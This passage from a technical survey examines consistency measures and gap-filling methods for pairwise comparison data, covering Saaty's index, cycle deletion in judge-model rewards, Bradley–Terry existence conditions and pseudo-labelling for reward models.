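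That understates the conflict, because the suspect answer helped to determine the weights. P and S can be compared without it, through Q or through R. Through Q, P is 2 × 1 = 2 times as good as S, and through R it is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 times as good. The geometric mean of the two is 1.22, so the judge's other answers imply that P is slightly better than S.

The analyst shows the judge this conflict and asks about the pair again. If the judge decides on reflection that P and S are equally good, the consistency ratio falls from 0.25 to 0.05. P's weight rises from 0.21 to 0.34, which moves it from third place to first. This single answer decides the winner, which is a good reason to let the judge make the correction instead of having software fill in 1.22.

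In larger matrices, several answers may need to change. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (Bozóki, 2013) uses optimisation to find the smallest number of entries that must be revised to bring the matrix under the limit. The same approach can also find the lowest inconsistency achievable with a given number of revisions. It is intended for software that lets decision makers review their answers as they go.

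With only three options, nobody can locate the worst answer, because all three are off by the same factor. In the annotators' triad that factor is 2 for every pair. A cycle is still a sensible place to look for errors. If random errors with probability e per pair are the only cause, a cycle contains one wrong answer with probability 1 − e and two with probability e, so the chance that any particular answer in it is wrong is

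((1 − e) + 2e) / 3 = (1 + e) / 3.

At an error rate of 20%, the rate that matched the retest data, an answer in a cycle has a 40% chance of being wrong. That is twice the chance for other answers, but each answer in the cycle is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the analyst picks one of these answers at random and asks again, the judge will change it 44% of the time, and about a quarter of those changes will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

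The larger difficulty for reward modelling is that there may be no single judge to go back to. The three annotators all answered in line with their own rankings, so asking them again would produce the same nine votes and the same cycle. The procedure makes sense if one true ranking lies behind the votes, but we cannot tell from the votes alone whether one does.

### Objections to the 10% limit

Saaty's ratio is the only index with a generally accepted limit, as Bozóki notes, but there is little justification for that limit. Obata and Shiraishi write that Saaty's original guideline, an index of at most 0.1, had no theoretical basis. Saaty later applied the same number to the ratio so that matrices of different sizes could be compared. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) calls it strange to impose a crisp rule on a concept as fuzzy as "large inconsistency",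 but keeps the rule because it is an established standard.

Critics disagree about whether the limit is too strict or too lenient. Szybowski and colleagues report frequent complaints that it is too strict. The judge whose honest answer was 36 would fail the test despite holding a consistent opinion, because answering 6, 6 and 9 gives a ratio of 0.19, nearly twice the limit. *Geometric mean method for judgement matrices* argues that the limit is too lenient, describing a five-option matrix that passes with a ratio of 0.08 but still leaves unacceptable errors in the weights.

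It is also unclear whether a ratio of 0.1 means the same for four options as for ten. Obata and Shiraishi propose a test for this. If we remove each option in turn from a matrix, the average index of the smaller matrices should equal the index of the original. One existing index multiplies the odds around each triad, adds the reciprocal of that product, subtracts 2 and averages the results over all triads. It passes the test because each triad appears in the same number of smaller matrices, so averaging over those matrices weights all triads equally. The geometric index and the cycle rate pass for the same reason. The share of prompts with at least one cycle fails the test because it rises with the number of responses per prompt.

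Averages also have a drawback, which Koczkodaj and Ryszard Szwarc illustrated with a matrix of ones and a single deviating entry. However extreme that entry is, Saaty's index tends to zero as the number of options grows, which they considered absurd. Brunelli disagrees. He compares the matrix to a student who gets one dreadful grade and then many excellent ones, and sees nothing absurd in letting the later grades make up for the first. He adds that the worst-triad index has the opposite problem. If one answer in a matrix of ones is 2, that index is 0.5 and the matrix fails, regardless of how many other comparisons agree. The index can also rate a matrix with three inconsistent triads out of ten as worse than one in which all ten are inconsistent.

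Which measure is better depends on the task. An analyst deciding which pair to ask about again wants the worst triad. An average is more relevant to whether the weights as a whole can be trusted, because one outlier among 45 comparisons barely changes them. The choice of index matters in practice. In simulations with 2,000 matrices, Brunelli found cases that one published index rated almost consistent and another rated extremely inconsistent.

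Applying the limit to votes raises a problem that doesn't arise with an AHP panel, because the index doesn't depend on the number of votes. The annotators' triad has a ratio of 0.43 with three votes per pair, and would have the same ratio with 300 votes per pair split 200 to 100. A rough standard error for the cycle sum is the square root of the sum of (1/wins + 1/losses) over the three pairs. If the votes are independent, this is 2.12 for three votes per pair and 0.21 for 300. With three votes per pair, the cycle sum of 2.08 is therefore about one standard error from zero, which is no evidence of inconsistency. With 300, it is almost ten standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence.

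If three responses are equally good and each pair gets ten votes, chance alone would put them over Saaty's limit of 0.1 more than a third of the time. They would need about 45 votes per pair to pass 95% of the time. But a cycle in which 58% of a very large group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pass with a ratio of 0.09, although the majority preferences contradict each other. A developer with pooled votes is better off testing whether the cycle sum differs from zero than comparing the ratio with that limit.

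### Why the indices fail on yes-or-no labels

Most preference data record only which response won. To build a judgment matrix, a developer would have to assign every win the same strength, say 9 to 1. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the answers are transitive, but the indirect ratio of A to C is 9 × 9 = 81 while the direct ratio is 9. The cycle sum is ln 9, or 2.20, the consistency index is 0.28, and the consistency ratio is 0.48. This transitive ranking scores worse than the annotators' cycle, which had a consistency ratio of 0.43.

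The random index of 0.58 assumes answers from the whole scale, but replacing it with one for win-or-lose answers doesn't lower the transitive triad's ratio enough. If an annotator answers at random and every win counts as 9 to 1, a quarter of triads are cycles with an index of 3.56 and the rest are transitive with an index of 0.28, so the average is 1.10. Dividing 0.28 by that average still gives a ratio of 0.26.

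A lower strength does solve the problem for triads. With wins coded as 2 to 1, a transitive triad has a ratio of 0.046 and passes, while a cycle has a ratio of 0.43 and fails. Any strength between 1.41 and 2.76 has this effect. But the index has then become a roundabout way of detecting cycles. If every win has strength k, the cycle sum is ln k in a transitive triad and 3 ln k in a cyclic one, ignoring the sign, and the geometric index of a complete matrix works out to

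(ln k)² × (1 + 8 × cycle rate) / 3.

The cycle rate is the only part of this formula that comes from the annotator. Counting cycles gives the same information without an arbitrary k, so Kendall and Babington Smith's count is the right tool for yes-or-no labels.

Some datasets, such as MultiPref, distinguish between slight and significant preferences. This gives the indices more information, but a developer must still choose a number for each level. If an annotator slightly prefers A to B and B to C, and significantly prefers A to C, the judgments are consistent when slight counts as 2 and significant as 4, but not when significant counts as 9.

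### Deleting contradictory judgments before training

Developers who train on a judge model's preferences also treat inconsistency as error, but they delete the judgments that cause cycles instead of returning to the judge about them. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, first called Deconflicted Graph Rewards and later Topological Consensus Rewards. It works inside a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each response relative to the group, so it uses no separate reward model.

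A judge model compares every pair of responses in the group. The program draws an arrow from the winner to the loser and leaves out ties. It then looks for an order of the responses that contradicts as few arrows as possible, and deletes the arrows that point backwards. Finding the best order is computationally hard for large groups, so the method builds one greedily:

1. Responses with no remaining losses go to the front of the order, and those with no remaining wins go to the back.
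2. If neither kind is left, the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses goes to the front.
3. The program removes each placed response from the graph and repeats the process with the rest.

Each response's score is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the training signal.

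Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge model, and compared several ways of handling cycles. They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Treatment of cycles | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No repair (win rate as reward) | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete a random arrow from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
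| Reverse a random arrow in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Least-squares scores (HodgeRank) | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Greedy near-minimal deletion | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Greedy deletion beats no repair by 1.3 points, about two standard errors of the difference and just short of significance in an ordinary t-test. The least-squares row gives more reason for caution. When every pair has been compared and ties count as zero, a response's least-squares score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the size of the group. After standardisation, this is the same reward as the win rate, except perhaps in how ties are treated. Two nearly identical rewards therefore produced results 0.9 points apart, and greedy deletion beat the better of them by only 0.4 points.

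The evidence is stronger on MT-Bench, where greedy deletion raised the first-turn score from 7.58 without repair to 8.06, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. But rating each response separately, without pairwise comparisons, reached 7.93. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3-8B with a different algorithm, greedy deletion raised the first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 7.46 and left the score on a writing benchmark essentially unchanged.

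Because reversal performed poorly, Liu and colleagues conclude that discarding a doubtful judgment is safer than reversing it. This is plausible, since a wrongly reversed arrow does more harm than a missing one, but their experiment offers little support for it. They chose the arrows to reverse at random, so reversal should be compared with random deletion, and the two differ by 0.6 points, or about one standard error.

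The method assumes that wrong judgments take part in more cycles than right ones. If the response ranked last in a large group beats the one ranked first, the mistake forms a cycle with nearly every response in between. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and an average error rate of 20%, 85% of the arrows the greedy method deleted were errors (76% with 8 responses and 92% with 12). Liu and colleagues say that the method needs at least four responses, and preferably eight or more, and that it is worse at telling wrong judgments from right ones with three.

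Deleting any one of the three arrows in the annotators' triad breaks the cycle, so there is no basis for choosing among them. Every response has one win and one loss, which leaves the greedy method with a three-way tie, and a program would typically pick whichever response comes first in its list. If that is A, the program deletes the arrow from C to A and the scores become 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C. If it is B, the order is B, C, A. Without repair, the three responses would have had equal rewards and the prompt would have had no effect on training, but deletion gives them a confident ranking that depends on the order of the list.

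Four responses aren't much better. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D and the judge model makes one mistake. It creates a cycle in three cases:

- If C beats A, the cycle consists of A, B and C, while D loses to all of them. Any of the three arrows will do.
- If D beats B, the cycle consists of B, C and D, while A beats all of them. Again the choice is arbitrary.
- If D beats A, there are two cycles, and the mistaken arrow is the only one they share. Deleting it is the unique smallest repair. The greedy method finds it only if it breaks a tie between A and B in favour of A.

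Liu and colleagues tested groups of four to seven responses in training and found that repair did better than no repair at every size. For groups that small, a program could try every order (5,040 for seven responses) and check whether the best repair is unique. When it isn't, leaving the tie in place would be more faithful to the data.

The method also depends on cycles being mistakes. Liu and colleagues accept that responses with different strengths may produce real cycles, and that deletion may then remove valid preferences.

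### Filtering the training data of a judge model

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a judge model's training data. A strong judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared responses from 14 language models in both orders of presentation. If its verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The program then groups responses connected by cycles, meaning that a chain of wins or ties leads from each response in the group to every other. Within each group, it replaces the original verdicts with a ranking by number of wins, and responses with equal wins are tied. The final training set contains only the original labels that agree with this reconstruction, about 80% of the total.

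Unlike greedy deletion, the filter removes all three labels in the annotators' triad. A, B and C have one win each, so all three pairs become ties, and none of the original labels is a tie. This avoids an arbitrary choice by discarding all the judge's answers about the triad, including any correct ones.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the filtered and unfiltered data and tested it on responses from seven other models. Filtering reduced non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50%. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect, so the improvement came from which labels were removed, not from the smaller dataset. Tests with a Llama model showed a similar drop.

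These percentages are far higher than the cycle rates of 5% to 15% reported for other judge models because they instead measure the share of responses that belong to a non-transitive group. A single mistaken verdict can put every response in such a group. If the last of seven responses beats the first and all other verdicts follow the ranking, the measure is 100%, although only 5 of the 35 triads are cycles. Verdicts that change with the order of presentation also enlarge the groups, because they count as ties and a tie connects two responses in both directions. Part of the improvement may therefore come from filtering out position bias.

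Agreement with human annotators rose much less, from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four of the roughly 650 questions in the human data. The gain varied from 0 to 1.2 points across the five training sets. Filtering clearly made the model contradict itself less, but there is only slight evidence that it made the model judge better. Yu and colleagues themselves describe how cycles can arise without carelessness, when one response is the most rigorous, another the richest and a third the most vivid.

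### Using the strength of the vote

Using more judges can make the choice of which arrow to delete less arbitrary. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues) combines the verdicts of several judge models, gives each arrow a weight equal to its votes, and looks for the deletions with the smallest total weight. Suppose 80% of judges prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. The order A, B, C contradicts 20 + 30 + 55 = 105 votes per 100 judges, while C, A, B contradicts 135 and B, C, A contradicts 155. The method therefore deletes the preference for C over A, which has the narrowest majority and is the most likely to be due to chance.

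In the main experiment, judge models chose the best of ten responses to each question. Combining the verdicts of three small judges gave an average score of 54.87 across five benchmarks without deletion and 56.98 with it. For a single large judge, Qwen2-72B, deletion raised the average from 53.07 to 55.02. Most of the benchmarks consist of programming, mathematics or factual questions with checkable answers. The error view is well justified for such questions, because a program that passes its tests is better than one that fails, even if a judge model's verdicts place both in a cycle. Even GPT-4o formed at least one cycle on 64% of the programming problems, but ten responses contain 120 triads, so a low cycle rate per triad is enough to produce that figure.

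Hu and colleagues prove that the chance of missing part of the true order falls exponentially with the number of judges if each judge is right more than half the time on every pair and their errors are independent. Judge models trained on similar data may well share errors, and extra votes don't remove a shared bias. Weights also don't help when the majorities are equally strong. In the annotators' triad each majority is 2 to 1, so the weights don't favour any of the three ways of breaking the cycle.

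## The view that missing comparisons can be inferred

Ten responses form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, but a consistent judgment matrix for n options contains only n − 1 independent numbers. Every entry is the ratio of two weights, so one weight can be set to any value, which leaves n − 1 to determine. If people's preferences are nearly consistent, nine answers about ten responses therefore determine the other 36, at least approximately. Inferring these missing comparisons is called completion.

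A comparison graph shows whether there are enough comparisons to infer the missing ones. It has a point for each option and a line for each comparison made. If a path of lines joins every pair of options, the graph is connected, and multiplying the odds along a path gives an estimate for any missing pair. The graph can be very sparse. Csató and Bozóki describe a ranking of the 149 teams at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, who played 810 of 11,026 possible matches (7.3%).

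How safely a missing comparison can be inferred also depends on why it is missing. Patrick Harker, who proposed one of the first completion methods in 1987, had in mind experts who were short of time, unsure of an answer, or unwilling on moral grounds to compare two options. If annotators skip the pairs they find hardest, their other answers may be a poor guide to the missing ones, so it is safer to infer comparisons that nobody asked them to make.

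### A chain of four responses

Suppose annotators compare response A with B, B with C, and C with D, and prefer the first response by 3 to 1 each time. Consistency implies odds of 9 to 1 for A over C and for B over D, and 27 to 1 for A over D, so 96% of annotators should prefer A to D, although nobody has compared them.

An AHP panel could not give that answer, because Saaty's scale stops at 9, and longer chains can exceed the scale by even more. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* points out that a chain of n options can imply a ratio as large as 9 to the power n − 1, which is 729 for four options.

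The additive rule for preference degrees fails here. Odds of 3 correspond to a degree of 0.75, so the degree for A over C is 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 1. The degree for A over D is then 1 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 1.25, which exceeds the maximum possible degree of 1.

The chain also can't reveal a wrong answer. It has no closed loop, so there is no cycle sum to check, and every consistency index is zero whatever the annotators said. If a software bug had swapped the labels in the comparison between B and C, the chain would look just as consistent, but fixing the bug would change the implied odds of A over D from 27 to 3.

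Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each pair had four votes, split 3 to 1, the standard error would be about 1.15 for each pair's log-odds and 2.0 for the log-odds of A over D. The estimated odds of A over D would be 27, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1,400. Because that interval includes 1, the three comparisons would not be enough to show that A is better than D.

### How analysts fill the gaps

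Harker's method works without estimating the missing entries first. In a consistent matrix, the missing entry for options i and j would be w(i)/w(j). Saaty's eigenvector method multiplies each row by the weights, so this entry would contribute w(i)/w(j) × w(j) = w(i). An analyst gets the same contribution by writing 0 in the gap and adding 1 to the diagonal entry of the row. For the chain, the matrix becomes:

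| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 3 |

Multiplying the matrix by weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 gives 108, 36, 12 and 4, which is four times the original weights. These weights are therefore the principal eigenvector, and the largest eigenvalue is 4, as it should be for four consistent options.

A second method fills in the missing entries so that the completed matrix is as consistent as possible on Saaty's index. Shiraishi and colleagues suggested this in 1998, and Bozóki, Fülöp and Rónyai worked out the solution in 2010. They showed that the problem becomes convex when the variables are the logarithms of the missing entries, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. Their algorithm adjusts one entry at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until the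 values converge. They also proved that the best completion is unique if and only if the comparison graph is connected. If nobody had compared A or B with C or D, for example, the graph would be disconnected, and an analyst could double the weights of C and D without contradicting any answer.

Logarithmic least squares needs even less adaptation, because the analyst simply leaves the missing pairs out of the sum of squared errors. At the solution, the log-weight of each option i is the average, over the options j that somebody compared with it, of

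ln w(j) + ln a(i,j).

This is a system of linear equations with a unique solution under the same connectedness condition. Csató and Bozóki give another interpretation. A spanning tree is a set of n − 1 comparisons that connects all the options without a loop, so it determines one set of weights. The least-squares weights are the geometric mean of the weights from all the spanning trees in the graph.

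The chain has only one spanning tree, and all three methods give 27 for A over D. Suppose a developer then asks annotators to compare A with D directly, and their votes split evenly. The four comparisons now form a loop, and leaving out any one of them gives a spanning tree. In the four trees, the odds of A over B are 3, 3, 3 and 1/9, which have a geometric mean of 1.32.

| Implied odds | A over B | A over C | A over D |
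|---|---|---|---|
| Chain alone | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| With the tie, logarithmic least squares | 1.32 | 1.73 | 2.28 |
| With the tie, Bradley–Terry (equal votes per pair) | 1.30 | 1.68 | 2.18 |

One new answer cut the estimate for A over D from 27 to about 2. Least squares adjusts all four answers by the same factor, 2.28, and nothing in the data shows which of them is wrong. Harker's method and minimising Saaty's index give the same weights as least squares in this example. Minimising Saaty's index and least squares always agree when there are four options. For a matrix with five options and one missing entry, Csató and Bozóki report that these two methods give values of 0.171 and 0.180 for the missing entry, a difference of about 5%.

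Developers of reward models have found a similarly small difference between methods. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, treated people's comparisons of simulated aircraft manoeuvres as an incomplete graph and first gave each manoeuvre a score. Whether they calculated the scores with least squares or Bradley–Terry made little difference. They kept the graph connected by having people compare each new manoeuvre with several earlier ones, chosen at random.

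### Filling the worst triad first

Least squares can rank an option below one it beat, even when the answers contain no cycles. Csató and Bozóki give an example with seven options and eleven comparisons, in which every win has the same strength. The first option wins all three of its comparisons, against the second option and the two weakest, but the second option receives a higher weight. The method treats each win as the same fixed ratio between two weights, so the wins over the two weakest options pull the first option's weight down. The ranking is the same whatever strength the analyst assigns to a win, so this could also happen with the yes-or-no labels in preference data.

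Lexicographic completion avoids the problem. Ágoston and Csató (2023), in *A lexicographically optimal completion for pairwise comparison matrices with missing entries*, start from the most inconsistent triad, measured by the factor between its direct and indirect ratios. The method has three steps, which the analyst repeats until every triad has a fixed value:

1. Choose missing entries that make the largest factor as small as possible.
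2. Find a triad whose factor cannot go any lower, and fix it at that value.
3. Set that triad aside and return to the first step with the rest.

On a logarithmic scale each round is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that software solves quickly. In one of Ágoston and Csató's examples, the answers are 2 for the first option over the second, 1 for the second over the third, 1 for the third over the fourth, and 8 for the second over the fourth. The last three answers form a triad that is off by a factor of 8 however the missing entries are filled in. Many completions leave the other triads no worse than that, so minimising only the worst factor doesn't settle the missing entries. The second round sets them to 4 for the first option over the third and 8 for the first over the fourth, which leaves each of the other triads off by a factor of 2.

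Again, the completion is unique if and only if the graph is connected. If the original answers contain no cycles and all wins have the same strength, weights from the completed matrix never contradict the direction of an answer. This is a good reason to prefer the method for yes-or-no labels. But for the loop of four responses, it gives the same completion as least squares.

### Estimates from additive consistency

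Enrique Herrera-Viedma and colleagues developed a method for filling in missing preference degrees. To estimate the degree for i over k, they apply the additive rule through every option j that somebody has compared with both, and average the results. They then treat the new estimates as known and repeat until no gaps remain. In the loop with the tie, the estimate for A over C is 1 through B and 0.25 through D. The average is 0.625, close to the 0.634 implied by the least-squares odds of 1.73.

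Without the tie, the method gives the impossible degree of 1.25. One remedy from the same group is to rescale all degrees to lie between 0 and 1. Here they range from −0.25 to 1.25, so the analyst adds 0.25 to each degree and divides by 1.5. A's degree over D becomes exactly 1, but the annotators' answers fall from 0.75 to 0.67. The rescaling changes real data to accommodate an estimate, and it still implies that nobody would prefer D to A. For reward modelling, where degrees are usually shares of votes, the multiplication rule is the better choice because it cannot produce a share below 0 or above 1.

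### Why the limit has to change

Saaty's limit of 0.1 is too lenient for an incomplete matrix because the random index behind it comes from complete matrices. Filling gaps as consistently as possible makes even random answers look more consistent, so the random matrices need the same number of gaps, filled in the same way. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* reports such a simulation, with a million random matrices for each combination of matrix size and number of missing entries. For four options, the random index falls from 0.884 with no gaps to 0.583 with one, 0.306 with two and 0.053 with three.

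Csató and Bozóki give an approximation for n options with m missing comparisons:

random index with gaps ≈ (1 − 2m / ((n − 1)(n − 2))) × random index without gaps.

A complete matrix has n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Determining the weights takes n − 1 of them, and the other (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 serve as checks. Each missing comparison removes one check. The bracket in the formula is the share of checks that remain, so the random index falls roughly in proportion to that share.

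The loop of four responses has a consistency index of 0.24. Dividing it by 0.884 gives a ratio of 0.27, while the correct divisor of 0.306 gives 0.78, not far from what random answers would produce. In a loop like this one, the old limit would let the direct comparison of A with D differ from the chain by a factor of up to 7.7, compared with 3.3 under the new limit.

The adjustment can also reveal errors earlier. In an experiment that Csató and Bozóki describe, a participant compared six summer houses. The ratio stayed below 0.1 throughout with the unadjusted index, but jumped after the seventh of 15 answers with the adjusted one. By then, one path through the answers implied that the first house was 14 times as good as the fourth, while another implied that it was 63 times as good. Software that monitored the adjusted ratio could have prompted the participant to reconsider straight away.

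The simulation allows only filled-in values between 1/9 and 9. Under the same restriction, the chain's entry for A over D could be at most 9 instead of 27. The consistency index would then be 0.025, and dividing it by 0.053 gives a ratio of 0.48, almost five times the limit, even though the answers don't contradict each other. A developer who works with odds has no reason to impose a ceiling of 9, and without it the ratio of a chain is meaningless, because the consistency index and the random index are both zero.

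### Choosing which pairs to compare

If the budget allows only some of the comparisons, it helps to consider the graph when choosing them. Suppose the answers have independent errors with equal variance on the log scale. In the chain, the estimate for A over D has three times the variance of a single answer. Adding a direct comparison of A and D closes the loop and reduces the variance to 0.75 times that of a single answer, which halves the standard error. Repeating the comparison of A and B instead would reduce the variance only to 2.5 times that of a single answer.

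*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies connectivity and margin (how clearly one response beats another) as the two properties that govern how much data a Bradley–Terry model needs.

The best–worst method is a popular compromise between a chain and a complete table. The judge first names the best and worst options, then compares the best with every other option and every other option with the worst. Each set has n − 1 comparisons, but both include the comparison of best with worst, so the total is 2n − 3. Ten options need 17 comparisons instead of the 45 in a complete table. Each middle option forms a triad with the best and the worst, which gives the analyst one consistency check per triad.

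The final weights may still contradict the judge's first choice. In an example with six options, the judge rates the best option twice as good as each of the others, but rates one of the others nine times as good as the worst. Least squares then gives the option rated nine times as good as the worst a weight of 27.8%, and the judge's best option only 26.5%. However, Csató and Bozóki report that when all the answers are whole numbers from 2 to 9, only 56 of the 134 million possible best–worst matrices for six options have this problem.

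If annotators only say which response is better, the second stage adds no information, because naming the best and worst responses already determines the winner of each of the 2n − 3 comparisons. The design is useful in reward modelling only if annotators also say how much better the preferred response is, or if different annotators make the later comparisons.

### Why completion adds no evidence

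If a developer filled every gap in a preference dataset with the probabilities from a fitted Bradley–Terry model and then refitted the model to the larger dataset, the scores would not change.

To see why, suppose the fitted model gives probability p to A over D, and the developer adds m artificial votes split in the proportion p to 1 − p. Let q be the probability that some new set of scores gives to the same pair. The loss on the artificial votes is

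m × (entropy of p + Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p).

The entropy doesn't depend on the scores. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when q equals p, which is the case at the original scores. The original scores therefore minimise the loss on the artificial votes. The developer found them by minimising the loss on the real votes, so they also minimise the total. The same argument covers any number of filled-in pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove the first step in general, showing that the Bradley–Terry loss on any dataset is a constant plus a weighted sum of such divergences over the compared pairs.

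Logarithmic least squares behaves the same way. Filling in a missing comparison with w(i)/w(j) adds an error term that is zero at the existing weights, so those weights still minimize the sum.

Adding inferred comparisons does make the estimate look more precise. With four votes on each pair in the chain, the log-odds of A over D have a standard error of 2.0. If a developer added 100 artificial votes on A and D, split in the ratio 27 to 1, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.5. A's lead over D would then seem beyond doubt, although the estimate would be the same and no annotator would have answered another question.

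Rounding the probabilities to definite wins is worse, because it changes the scores. Suppose the developer adds a single win for each missing pair in the chain: A over C, B over D and A over D. Training the model on its own guesses in this way makes it more confident, raising the fitted odds of A over D from 27 to about 44.

### When the scores have no finite values

The chain had votes on both sides of every pair. Preference data often contain only one vote per pair, and then a connected graph isn't enough for Bradley–Terry to produce finite scores. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat D once each, widening the gaps between the scores always reduces the loss. The total loss is 0.38 nats when neighbouring scores are 2 points apart and 0.02 when they are 5 apart, and it approaches zero only as the gaps become infinite. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry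 model* describes the same problem in terms of estimated probabilities of 0 or 1.

In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition under which finite and unique scores exist. Each vote can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models (2022)* explains that such scores exist if and only if a path of arrows leads from every option to every other, which makes the graph strongly connected. The chain fails this condition because no path leads from D back to A.

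Completion by transitivity cannot fix this, because the inferred wins of A over C, B over D and A over D all point the same way as the original comparisons. A perfectly transitive set of single votes never has finite Bradley–Terry scores, however many pairs it covers. A finite fit requires some contradiction between votes. For example, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has finite scores, all equal. According to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE (2021)*, for enough contradiction to be likely, there must be sufficient comparisons and the options must not be too far apart in quality.

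If the condition fails, a statistician can adjust the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails (2014)* modifies the win counts so that the graph is always strongly connected. A simple version adds half a vote to each side of every compared pair. One vote for A over B becomes 1.5 to 0.5, or odds of 3, so three single votes reproduce the chain and its implied odds of 27. Adding a whole vote to each side instead gives each step odds of 2 and A over D odds of 8. Much of what looks like a strong preference for A comes from the choice of adjustment.

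A neural reward model won't produce infinite scores in practice, because its developers stop training after a limited number of steps and the model uses the same parameters to score every response. The size of the gaps between scores then depends partly on when the developers stop training.

### Adding labels by transitivity

Developers of reward models for simulated robots have used completion to get more training pairs from each human answer. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the developer can also train on A over C. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, in which people compare each new recording of a robot's behaviour with one they have already judged, so that the answers link up. Hwang and colleagues report that the better of SeqRank's two versions improved average reward by 29.0%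 in walking tasks and success rates by 25.0% in manipulation tasks, compared with asking about unrelated pairs.

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) went further and built complete rankings. Their method, LiRE, compares each new recording with the middle of an existing ranked list, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it finds the recording's place. Every pair in the list then becomes a training example. With 500 answers, LiRE obtained about 5,700 training pairs, or 11 per answer. The data was less varied, however, because those answers covered only about 240 recordings, while 500 unrelated pairs would have covered 1,000.

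In most of their tests, a program replaced the human annotator and judged by the task's true reward. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula and 500 answers, the ranked lists raised a robot's success rate from 10% to 23% at closing a box, from 50% to 66% at turning a dial and from 51% to 58% at pulling a lever. The standard deviations over six runs were around 10 points, so no single result is decisive. The gains were larger with a modified formula that uses r in place of exp(r), where success at closing the box rose from 11% to 52%.

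These gains don't contradict the proof. LiRE changes which questions people answer, and it treats each inferred win as certain instead of giving it the fitted probability. It also trains a network, and an extra pair can change how that network weighs the features of a recording. The experiments don't separate the benefit of the inferred labels from the benefit of asking better questions.

Inferred labels are less reliable than direct ones. Suppose annotators pick the wrong response 20% of the time, all rankings of three responses are equally likely beforehand, and the annotators have preferred A to B and B to C. By Bayes' rule, A is better than C with probability

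(1 − e²) / (1 + 2e − 2e²),

where e is the error rate. That is 73%, compared with 80% for a direct answer. With an error rate of 5%, it is 91% compared with 95%. A label with a 73% chance of being right is still useful, especially if it costs nothing.

The errors are not independent, though. Suppose a list has 15 recordings and a new one is better than all of them. If the annotator wrongly judges it worse than the eighth and makes no further mistakes, it ends up in ninth place, so one wrong answer produces eight wrong labels. Counting cycles cannot detect these errors, because labels from a ranked list are always transitive.

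Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the answers to test the effect of errors. LiRE's success rate fell less than that of independent pairs, and in the lever task LiRE with 30% of answers reversed still succeeded more often than independent pairs with none reversed. This suggests that the correct answers in a list can outweigh a few wrong ones. But the errors were random and the underlying preferences came from a single reward. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, inferring the third preference from the first two gives a wrong label even when every annotator answers honestly.

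### Labels from a partly trained reward model

Another way to fill gaps is to train a reward model on the available comparisons, use it to label the others, and train again on these "pseudo-labels" as well. According to *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback (2025)*, the earlier method SSRM labels existing pairs if the model is confident about them, while another, SPA, generates new responses during training and labels those. The paper's own method, SSPO, can label a single response without a pair, as a winner if its score is above a threshold and a loser otherwise.

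Single responses are plentiful, but a threshold requires scores to be comparable across prompts, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't ensure that. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two responses that score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and two that score 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt as winners and both responses to the second as losers.

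Their remedy is a small penalty that pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. The two pairs would then ideally score 0.5 and −0.5. PerSPL trains a reward model for individual users. It uses each user's labelled pairs to estimate how likely a given score is to belong to a preferred response, and labels only the responses it is confident about. It then restarts training with the real and artificial labels together, and repeats the cycle.

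The table shows how often the models predicted the choices of users whose comparisons they had trained on. In HelpSteer2, the users are simulated from human ratings, and a lower diversity setting makes their tastes differ more. The Reddit data contain real people's choices between summaries.

| Dataset | Human labels only | Pseudo-labels, no centring | Pseudo-labels with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
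| HelpSteer2, setting 0.1 | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
| HelpSteer2, setting 0.01 | 65.4% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per user | 69.5% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit, 150 labels per user | 69.0% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

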